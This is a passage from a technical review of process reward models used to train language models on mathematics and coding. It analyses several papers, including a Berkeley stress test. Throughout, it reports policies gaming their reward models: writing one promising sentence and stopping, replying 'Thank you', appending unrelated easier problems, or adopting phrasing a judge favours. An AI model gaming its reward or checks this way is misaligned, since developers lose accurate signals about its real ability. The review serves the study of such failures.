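Rahman and colleagues say the last two failures happened "without step penalties", which implies that the successful runs had them. They do not give a formula for these penalties or say how large they were, so other researchers cannot reproduce the successful runs from the paper or tell how much of the accuracy came from the penalties.

The same penalty would not work for both formulas, because a deduction for each step would discourage splitting but strengthen the incentive to merge. To prevent both splitting and merging, a developer would have to penalise responses outside some range, such as 5 to 25 steps. A hard problem may need more steps than an easy one, so a fixed range would sometimes penalise a sensible solution.

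If the right number of steps is known, the developer can require it. In one *RL Tango* test, the policy must join the last letters of a list of words, and the prompt requires exactly one step per word. Most mathematics problems have no natural number of steps.

Another option is to avoid counting steps in the reward. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues use the PRM only to find the first error in a wrong response. Text before the error gets a fixed reward of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and text from the faulty step onwards gets 0. Every token of a correct response gets 1. They then subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

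Cutting the correct part into more steps does not raise $\alpha$. A small incentive to split may remain, because the PRM identifies the faulty step rather than the exact faulty word. If that step also contains sound reasoning, splitting it moves the sound part into the text that receives $\alpha$.

The verdict-only formula avoids the problem more simply, because its reward does not depend on the number of steps. The PRM still evaluates every step, but the policy gets no direct information about which one was wrong.

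### Accuracy under the four formulas

Rahman and colleagues compared the formulas on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The selective method averaged 44.0%, the *RL Tango* formula 41.2% and the verdict-only formula 41.1%. Verifiable reward averaged 38.0%.

The selective method's lead of 2.9 points is weak evidence that step-level credit helps. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the three-benchmark average by 1.1 points, and the lead amounts to fewer than three AIME problems. In the paper's main results, the verdict-only method averages 45.1% on these benchmarks, 4.0 points higher than in this comparison. That difference between two results for the same method is larger than the selective method's lead.

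How the judge reached its verdict appears to matter more. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the policy averaged 41.1% with a judge that wrote out its reasoning, 34.0% with one that gave step judgements without reasoning, and 33.5% with one that gave only a verdict. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gain to richer feedback from the written reasoning. But the policy receives only a 0 or a 1 and never sees the reasoning, so the reasoning can help only by improving the verdicts.

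ProcessBench scores did not predict this result. The judge without written reasoning scored higher, at 67.5 compared with 65.7. Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their runs with the PURE code.

### Whether the PRM beats known answers

The main claim is that training with the PRM's verdict produces a better model than training with known answers. On six benchmarks, the verdict-only method averaged 47.4% and verifiable reward 43.9%. Those figures come from one response per problem, in which the policy always chose its most likely next token. Rahman and colleagues also sampled 16 responses per problem and averaged the results:

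| Benchmark | Known answers, one response | PRM verdict, one response | Known answers, average of 16 | PRM verdict, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.7% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 59.1% | 66.3% | 56.3% | 62.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0% | 42.7% | 36.1% | 38.4% |
| Minerva Math | 37.5% | 40.1% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
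| Average | 43.9% | 47.4% | 41.4% | 45.2% |

With one response per problem, the lead on each AIME set is a single problem. The averages over 16 responses are more convincing because they depend less on luck, and the lead is still 3.7 points. The PRM's verdict is ahead on all six benchmarks. However, repeated sampling does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

The advantage also depends on the judge's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, the PRM averaged 44.1% with one response per problem, about the same as known answers. Over 16 responses it averaged 40.3%, about a point below known answers.

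If the lead is real, the PRM must differ from the answer key in some useful way, perhaps by rejecting lucky guesses, because a perfect judge of final answers would give the same rewards as the key. The format rules may also have helped, since the formula for verifiable reward does not include them. Rahman and colleagues ruled out the possibility that any reward would have worked. When they assigned rewards at random, accuracy on the three-benchmark test stayed at its starting level of 29.7%.

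The PRM started from a model with twice as many parameters as the policy and learned from the judgements of a still larger one, so it brought in mathematical knowledge that the run with known answers did not have. The comparison therefore does not show that a model can learn better from its own judgements than from known answers. It does suggest that a developer with a strong model but no answer key can use that model to train a smaller one.

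Rahman and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, although they hope to use it in fields without known answers, where gaming would be harder to notice. When the policy appended unrelated problems, its training reward was perfect, and the failure was visible only because the test problems had known answers.

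## Training on process scores alone: the Berkeley stress test

In *Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026), Tiwari and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested what happens when a PRM is the only source of reward. They edited finished solutions to see how two open PRMs would score them, searched for text that would raise the scores, and trained policies on them.

### The training runs

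Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using rewards from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B in one run and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the other. Neither run rewarded correct answers directly. The team checked the policy's answers against the known ones throughout training, but only to measure accuracy.

With Skywork's PRM, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and stop.

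Training could not undo this collapse. The sentence already earned the maximum reward, so no other response could beat it. Once every response in a group was the same, GRPO's advantages were zero.

### Why the two PRMs failed differently

Qwen's PRM looks for wrong steps, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response. The opening sentence contains no error because it makes no mathematical claim. Stopping there is safest because another step could lower the minimum score but not raise it. Stopping early was also safest for the PURE policies that replied "Thank you."

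Skywork's PRM instead estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. An opening sentence does not help solve a hard problem, so it should receive little reward. To get more, the policy has to write something that looks like progress. Even when it cannot solve the problem, it can imitate solutions that the PRM has learned to associate with success. In this test, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning.

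The two PRMs also differ in size and training data, so the experiment does not prove that the training target caused the difference. A cleaner test would be to train two PRMs of the same size on the same solutions, one to predict success and the other to find errors.

### Separating style from content

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned from Skywork's PRM by rewording its responses to AIME 2025 problems, which the policy had not trained on. They kept the mathematics the same, so "compute the sum of the first three terms" might become "add the initial three numbers together". The policy's scores should stay about the same if it had learned to reason better, but fall if it had learned phrases that the PRM favours.

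The untrained policy's mean score was 0.246. Training raised it to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that rewording removed is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The paper attributes this share to style and the other 57% to content. But "content" here means anything that rewording leaves unchanged, including the number of steps, the choice of equations and a confident final answer. Since the policy solved almost none of its training problems, most of the 57% probably doesn't reflect better mathematics either.

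The test also lacks a control. Rewording might lower the score of any response, not just the trained policy's, and the team could have checked this by rewording the untrained policy's responses too. Their tests on edited solutions suggest the effect would be small.

### What happens when the solution is edited

For these tests, the team edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits kept the meaning and four introduced a fault or removed information. GPT-4o checked the edits. The table shows the average change in the PRM's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

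| Edit | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question replaced with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

In one example of a replaced question, the solution works out how far a man walks to his job, but the question is about the length of a rope. In an example of changed numbers, the man's job is 8 miles away, but the solution still uses 3 miles.

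The paper contradicts itself on the replaced questions. Its conclusion says that Qwen's PRM misses mismatches between question and solution and that Skywork's shows the opposite pattern, but Qwen's PRM lowered its scores more on average than Skywork's did. A figure caption also says Qwen's PRM misses unfounded assumptions, although these lowered its scores by an average of 0.78. The averages for the replaced questions do show that neither PRM reliably rejects a solution to the wrong question. The change in Qwen's scores for these solutions had a standard deviation of 0.35, larger than the average drop, so many mismatched solutions probably kept most of their score.

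The small score changes in the first four rows may be slight underestimates. The team inspected an edit by hand only if it moved the score by more than 0.5, and discarded it if it was faulty. Faulty edits that moved the score less could therefore have stayed in the data.

The search for text that raises scores found meaningless strings that greatly inflated the small Skywork PRM's scores, but it mostly failed to inflate those of the two larger PRMs.

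### Whether PRMs are "fluency detectors"

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning, but this doesn't describe Qwen's PRM well. When a number in the question was changed, the solution was as fluent as before, yet its score fell by 0.85. The PRM failed in training because it gave full marks to a one-sentence response that contained no reasoning to check.

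Qwen's PRM also misses many errors. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tested it on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with labelled steps. It accepted 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones. They attribute this to training data in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. In PRM800K, for example, 73% of the steps are correct, even though only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout.

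The description fits Skywork's PRM better, since an unfounded assumption lowered its scores by only 0.15 on average. But if its scores depend on fluency, it is odd that rewording changed them by only 0.02 in the edited solutions and by 0.169 after training. Part of the explanation may be that the edited-solution tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of the PRM, whereas training used the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

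Training also reinforces phrasings that score unusually well. Rewording changed Skywork's scores by 0.02 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.05, so some phrasings scored noticeably better than others. When all the responses to a problem are wrong, a difference of a few hundredths can decide which one GRPO reinforces. A policy can accumulate many such small advantages over hundreds of updates, so a PRM that seems insensitive to style in a static test may still push the policy toward a particular style.

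Other tests find that superficial changes matter more than the Berkeley table suggests. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added steps that only restated or rechecked earlier ones, which raised the score from Qwen's PRM by more than 10% in about 48% of solutions. Some of the disagreement may come from how step scores are combined into a score for the whole response. Their analysis covers PRMs that average the step scores, and an extra step can raise an average. If the response's score is its lowest step score, an extra step can raise it only by changing how the PRM scores later steps.

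### Consistency with the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, that reward models' scores depend on whether a text is coherent and hardly on whether the solution answers the question. They tested two Skywork PRMs and two RLHFlow reward models. Removing the question changed the scores least, replacing it with another question changed them more, and changing the numbers in the original question often changed them most, especially on grade-school problems.

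They also used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| What the PRM received | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution and a different question | 64.7% | 23.2% |
| No PRM, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |

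The two columns differ so much because one set of solutions came from a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the other from a weak 1-billion-parameter general model.

Xu and colleagues take the small drop in accuracy when the question is removed as evidence that the PRMs do not need to understand the problem, but a capable judge could reconstruct much of the question from a solution, which usually repeats the numbers and conditions it uses. The results with replaced questions are not evidence of a fault either. Every candidate is then wrong for the question shown, so even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer one, and accuracy should fall to about the level of a single solution, as it did with both PRMs.

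These results show that the PRMs use the question when they are given one. They don't show which of the two Berkeley PRMs detects mismatches better, because the study did not include Qwen's. They also concern rankings, whereas a policy in training benefits from any wrong response that scores higher than its other attempts. A PRM can rank ordinary solutions well and still give a good score to a neat solution to an easier problem, as happened in the ScalePRM runs.

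### PRMs applied to reasoning models

The Berkeley policy was an ordinary instruction-following model. Models trained to reason at length write differently, in that they try several approaches, question their own work and go back to correct mistakes. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested whether Qwen's PRM could guide such models. Their experiment involved no training. At each step, a model wrote five possible continuations, the PRM scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one.

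The four standard mathematics models in the study improved on all three benchmarks, by between 1 and 15 percentage points. The three reasoning models usually did slightly worse:

| Reasoning model | OlympiadBench, without → with PRM | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
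| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |

Accuracy fell in eight of the nine comparisons, but four of the drops were about a point or less. In the ninth, the DeepSeek model gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in the study. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models. The resulting accuracy is also higher than the 32% of problems that the same model solved at least once in four unguided attempts, so the figure is worth checking.

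Dontsov and colleagues then trained simple linear models to predict the PRM's score from the activity in each of its 28 layers. For standard models' text, the predictions were close to useless in the early layers and became good only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' text, activity in the second layer already predicted more than 60% of the variation in scores. They take this as a sign that the PRM judges reasoning models' text by its surface features.

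To identify what the PRM responds to, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features. They found 50 features that were more active on reasoning models' text, and judged that 40 of them responded to formatting such as white space, unusual characters and punctuation. This doesn't establish that these features cause the poor scores, because the search selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, which differ in formatting. To test this, the researchers would have to switch the features off and see whether the PRM's judgement improved.

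Self-correction may be another cause. Many PRMs rest on the assumption, stated in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. But a reasoning model can make a mistake, correct it and reach the right answer by sound means. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) described PRMs designed for this kind of reasoning as underexplored. If the training reward is the lowest step score, a mistake that the policy later corrects lowers the reward as much as one it never corrects, so training does not reward self-correction.

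### How far the Berkeley result reaches

The training runs used a small policy on 30 problems that it could hardly ever solve. These are unfavourable conditions for a PRM. Agrawal and colleagues derive the share of accepted responses that are really correct. If the policy is right with probability $p$, and the PRM accepts every correct response and a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, the share is

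$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.69, the rate at which Qwen's PRM accepted wrong steps. If the policy solves half its problems, 59% of the accepted responses are correct. If it solves 3%, as on AIME, only about 4% are correct, so the policy has almost no good examples to learn from.

A stronger policy on easier problems can learn something from process scores alone, as one of the PURE policies did before it began to game its PRM. The Berkeley runs show that a policy can earn a high process reward while failing completely, but not how often this happens under more typical conditions.

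The quality of the step checker matters too. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K without a PRM. A program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. An empty opening sentence earns nothing because it matches no calculation. Responses with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference lost reward. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for a reward based on the final answer alone.

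Even so, the reasoning got worse in some respects. In a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the responses were logically well formed, compared with 40% after training on final answers. The responses from process training also had more unnecessary steps and often contradicted themselves. The method needs a worked solution for every training problem, and that solution includes the calculation that gives the answer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of process information from that of answer information.

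### Possible remedies

A developer can train the PRM to be stricter. Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen's PRM to score the correct step above the wrong one in pairs that continue the same partial solution. The retrained PRM accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, but rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original. On MATH-500 the difference was only 1.6 points, and both policies scored 0% on AIME. The paper gives no scores for the untrained policy, so it is unclear whether either run improved it. Stricter error detection would not prevent the collapse in the Berkeley run, because "let's solve this problem step by step" is an acceptable first step.

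Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, though they did not test this. Using the lower of the two scores should prevent the empty sentence from earning a high reward if Skywork's PRM scores it poorly. An elaborate wrong solution might still score well on both.

They also recommend checking the final answer as well as the steps, which kept most of the PURE runs stable. But on the AIME problems, adding an outcome reward would have changed little, because almost every group would have contained only wrong answers, so the process scores would still have determined the update.

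## Making process scores depend on the final answer

A PRM sometimes gives a high score to a fluent solution with a wrong answer. If developers know the right answer, they can limit how much such a score affects training. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a method called PROGRS, which compares the process scores of wrong responses only with one another. Stricter methods use a process reward only when the final answer is correct.

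### Centring the scores of wrong responses

PROGRS first computes the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. It also gives each response a process score $S_i$ and adjusts that score if the answer is wrong:

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if response } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean process score of the wrong responses in the group. The final advantage is

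$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\tilde{S}_i$$

The paper calls the subtraction outcome-conditioned centring. It gives no value for the weight $\lambda$, so this example uses 1:

| Response | Process score | Outcome advantage | Total with raw scores | Total with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.85 | +1 | +1.85 | +1.85 |
| Correct | 0.75 | +1 | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
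| Wrong | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

With raw scores, training barely discourages the wrong response that scored 0.90. Centring the scores restores most of the penalty, although this response is still penalised less than the other wrong one.

In one example from the paper, the policy had to maximise $(wx+xy+yz)/(w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)$ for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The argument was tidy and received a process score of 0.736. The wrong responses in its group averaged 0.643, and centring subtracted that average, leaving a process bonus of 0.093.

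Training can still reinforce some wrong responses after centring. If only one of eight responses is correct, each wrong one has an outcome advantage of −0.38. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong response whose process score is 0.4 above the average for wrong responses then gets a positive total advantage.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the average update. Their argument relies on the fact that the gradient of a response's log-probability averages zero over everything the policy might write. But it does not average zero over wrong responses alone:

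$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

Subtracting a positive number from the advantage of every wrong response pushes the policy away from wrong answers. Centring changes the average update, which is probably why it helps.

### How well centring worked

The process score comes from a PRM with 7 billion parameters, which stays fixed during training. PROGRS splits each response into windows of three steps. If the step scores in a window have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the window scores

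$$0.4\,\mu + 0.6\,\mu\,e^{-2\sigma/\mu}$$

and the response's process score is the average over its windows. The second term is a coherence penalty, which lowers the score when neighbouring steps differ in quality. Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.7 but a window score of 0.47, while three steps of 0.7 keep the full 0.7. A policy could exploit this by writing steps of uniformly middling quality, and the paper does not test for that.

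Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH problems. The outcome-only baseline used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over ten runs, though it is unclear from the paper whether these include separate training runs.

| Method and group size | MATH-500 | Olympiad-Bench | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
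| Outcome only, 16 | 69.7 | 32.0 | 18.8 | 52.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Outcome only, 8 | 68.4 | 31.3 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 8.7 | 12.3 |
| PROGRS, 8 | 74.9 | 35.1 | 22.1 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| PROGRS without centring, 8 | 67.8 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| PROGRS without coherence penalty, 8 | 71.8 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 50.5 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

Without centring, the model did slightly worse than the outcome-only models on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The paper calls centring the main safeguard, but removing the coherence penalty lowered the average across the six benchmarks by almost as much (3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for removing centring).

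A comparison using groups of four responses suggests that the treatment of correct responses also matters. An alternative that subtracted the whole group's mean process score from every response scored 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. In the example above, this alternative would give the wrong responses advantages of −0.85 and −1.25, discouraging them slightly more than PROGRS does. Its main effect is to cut the advantages of the correct responses to +1.10 and +1.00. The larger advantages that PROGRS gives correct responses may therefore explain much of its lead. The paper says PROGRS was best on all six benchmarks in this comparison, but the alternative scored higher on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

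The gains were less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS led on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, but an outcome-only model was ahead on both AIME sets and scored 66.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 57.0% for PROGRS. These comparisons also leave out the compute needed to run the PRM.

Correct responses keep their raw process scores, so a policy can still gain by writing in a style the PRM favours. The incentive is weaker than under ordinary GRPO because PROGRS does not divide the process scores by their standard deviation. If four correct responses have scores between 0.80 and 0.86, all four get positive advantages of about the same size. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning in correct responses improved or only their process scores rose. Response length on MATH-500 was 684 tokens, compared with 674 for the outcome-only model with the same group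 size. This small difference is some evidence against padding.

### Process rewards only for correct programs

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, reward the reasoning behind a program only if the program passes all its tests. They first called the method Posterior-GRPO and later renamed it Consistency-Gated GRPO. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests passed}]\;R_{\text{process}}$$

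where the format and test rewards are 0 or 1 and the process reward lies between 0 and 1. A wrong program earns no process reward, however good its reasoning looks.

To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems. The same model then produced an improved version and a version with subtle flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

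Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 58.5% on four families of coding benchmarks when trained with this method, and 54.9% when trained on format and tests alone. In a separate mathematics experiment, the method averaged 51.5% and the baseline 48.0%, but the two tied on MATH-500 and differed by only two problems on AIME 2024.

Fan and colleagues also tried adding the process reward for every program, right or wrong. The process reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on coding problems stagnated. Multiplying the process reward by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it for every program, but worse than adding it only for correct ones.

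The condition does not make the process score reliable among correct programs. On the team's benchmark of 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the reward model chose the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GRPO uses these scores at full strength when all the programs in a group pass, so a style that the reward model happens to score highly could strongly influence training.

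The paper offers only limited evidence on this point. On one of the coding benchmarks, responses were 23.4% shorter than after outcome-only training, so the policy was not simply padding its reasoning. In one example, the reward model scored the new policy's reasoning 0.22 and the outcome-only policy's 0.06. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model is well calibrated, but a policy trained to raise a score should score higher whether or not its reasoning has improved.

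Fan and colleagues also tested whether the reward model was learning the style of the model that wrote its examples. When two models wrote the examples instead of one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.3%. They suggest that the mixture added noise. The drop could also mean that part of the original accuracy came from recognising the first model's style, since that model also wrote the benchmark's reasoning.

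### Ranking correct responses separately

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, compare the reasoning of correct responses only with that of other correct responses. A 20-billion-parameter judge reads the problem, a reference solution and the response, and scores the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. If $p_i$ is that score, the process advantage of a correct response is

$$A_i^{\text{proc}} = \frac{p_i - \text{mean}_{\text{correct}}(p)}{\text{std}_{\text{correct}}(p)}$$

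The process advantage is zero for wrong responses, and for a correct response that is the only correct one in its group. PAPO adds it to the ordinary outcome advantage. With the process scores from the earlier example, the four combined advantages would be +2, 0, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify tiny differences in a fine-grained score, but the judge's three-level scale avoids this.

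The process advantage can outweigh correctness. Suppose six of eight responses are correct, and the judge gives one of the six a lower score than the others. That response gets a total advantage of −1.66, almost as low as the −1.73 for a wrong answer. In a group of 16 with 12 correct responses, a correct response scored lower than the other 11 would get −2.74, far below the −1.73 for wrong ones. PAPO's standard group size of eight narrowly prevents this reversal.

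Tan and colleagues tested PAPO on five models and six benchmarks, and it beat outcome-only training in 28 of 30 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also compared other ways of using the judge:

| Reward | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3% |
| Process only | 44.0% |
| Outcome multiplied by process | 46.7% |
| PAPO, with process scores normalised over all responses | 49.6% |
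| PAPO | 51.3% |

With the process reward alone, accuracy later fell to 2.4% while the reward approached its maximum. On one hard number theory problem, all three sampled responses began sensibly and then switched to the same easy exercise about vectors. One of the ScalePRM policies had gamed its judge in a similar way, by adding a matrix problem.

Multiplying the rewards also gives wrong answers no process reward. According to the paper, multiplication provides almost no signal when all the responses are correct and have similar process scores. But in such a group, multiplication and PAPO give identical advantages. If the gap between 46.7% and 51.3% is not chance, it must come from groups with both correct and wrong responses, where PAPO gives more weight to differences in reasoning.

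PAPO tested for style effects more thoroughly than PROGRS or ReCode did. Three people scored the reasoning in 500 responses from the untrained model. On the 332 with correct answers, the judge matched their majority verdict 94.6% of the time. Agreement was similar for short and long responses. For responses with phrases about checking the answer, the judge's average score was only slightly higher than the human average, at 0.88 compared with 0.86.

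These responses came from the model before training, so they cannot reveal habits it learned from the judge. On problems that both trained models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit check, compared with 22.7% after outcome-only training. The additional checks may be useful verification, or partly a style that earns better scores. Repeating the human check on the trained model's responses would help distinguish the two. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not rule out bias in the judge.

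They also replaced the judge's scores with random numbers or response length, still comparing only correct responses. Outcome-only training ended at 43.0% and PAPO at 49.7%, while the two runs with random scores ended at 37.4% and 38.5%, and the run with length at 40.5%. PAPO's gain therefore did not come merely from creating differences among correct responses or from favouring long ones. All three replacements did worse than outcome-only training, so a bad process score can do harm even when it is used only to compare correct responses.

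### Groups with no correct response

ReCode's process reward and PAPO provide no training signal when every response in a group is wrong. On very hard problems, a policy may therefore learn nothing from most groups. Tan and colleagues reduced this effect by removing training problems that a reference model never solved.

PROGRS still ranks the wrong responses, which can help if the PRM recognises partial progress. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their gains on Minerva Math. But they did not test a version that ignores the process scores of wrong responses, so it is unclear whether ranking them helped.

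The ranking can also reinforce gaming. In the Berkeley stress test, a PRM gave a perfect score to an opening sentence that promised to solve the problem. Suppose one of eight wrong responses is just that sentence, with a score of 1.0, and the other seven are real attempts that average 0.4. The group's mean is 0.475, so with $\lambda = 1$ centring gives the sentence an advantage of +0.525, and training would reinforce it. ReCode and PAPO would give it no process reward.

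Zhang and colleagues' conditional reward modelling instead trains the PRM to connect each step to the final answer. It multiplies the steps' estimated chances of avoiding a fatal error to get the chance that the whole solution succeeds. If three steps have estimated error probabilities of 2%, 10% and 50%, the solution's estimated chance of success is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.44. The PRM learns to make this product high for solutions with correct answers and low for the rest, and to locate the first fatal error. On six mathematics benchmarks, the policy averaged 43.7% when trained with only a reward for correct answers, 48.5% with only these step rewards, and 49.7% with both. Without known answers, the step rewards track correctness during policy training only as well as the PRM can estimate it. Zhang and colleagues tested for excessive length and repetition, but not for other changes in style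 among correct responses. The trained policy used more phrases such as "let's check", which they interpret as self-reflection, but these phrases do not show that it was checking its work effectively.

### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

Requiring a correct answer does not ensure that the reasoning behind it is sound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied this problem in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final answers. They collected 680 responses to 170 problems. A language model proposed categories of failure, and four human annotators then checked and classified the responses:

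| Failure behind a correct answer | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing a few values and declaring a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumping from confused working to the right answer | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
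| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps may come from remembered answers. When Mang and colleagues asked the model for an answer without any reasoning, the correct one was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other failures. They call the link to memorisation a correlation, since the model might also have estimated some answers.

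To reward sound reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and list specific checks, such as whether the solution verifies a constraint or justifies a conclusion. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and a separate 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the scores. This model supplied the reward when the team trained a policy on about 9,000 problems.

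The rubric score replaced the outcome reward, so a wrong answer could still earn partial credit. PAPO instead uses one general rubric for all problems and rewards reasoning only in correct responses.

On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted. That share was 26.7% after outcome-only training and 62.6% after rubric training. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for small mistakes.

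These error counts exclude flawed solutions that received a perfect rubric score, because Mang and colleagues wanted to study errors that the reward could detect. But a policy that had learned to game the rubric would produce the kind of solution they excluded. In an earlier test of the reward model, 17.6% of solutions with the top score had flawed reasoning.

The improvement looks smaller in the human annotations than in the error counts. To check Gemini's reliability, people examined solutions with correct final answers from both policies. They found flawed reasoning in 153 of 457 solutions (33%) after rubric training and 152 of 403 (38%) after outcome-only training. The comparison is imperfect because the rubric-trained policy solved more problems, and the extra ones may have been harder. Gemini caught nearly all the flawed solutions that people identified, but it rejected about 17% of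 the sound ones.

A policy might also learn to earn rubric points through presentation. The example rubric given to Gemini awards one point for stating a strategy and three for drawing the conclusion explicitly. Responses became longer during training. Mang and colleagues argue that gaming does not explain this, because longer responses were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). But that correlation does not show whether length raises the rubric score, and hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more errors. A better test would be to add explanatory phrases to finished solutions without changing the mathematics and measure how much the rubric score rises.

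## Rewarding agreement between answers

Unlike PROGRS, ReCode and PAPO, a majority-vote reward does not require a way to check the final answer to every training problem. The policy answers a problem many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and each response earns 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), in 2025. Because the model never sees the correct answers, it can train on the test problems it has to solve. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) follows TTRL in sampling 64 responses for the vote and training on 32 of them.

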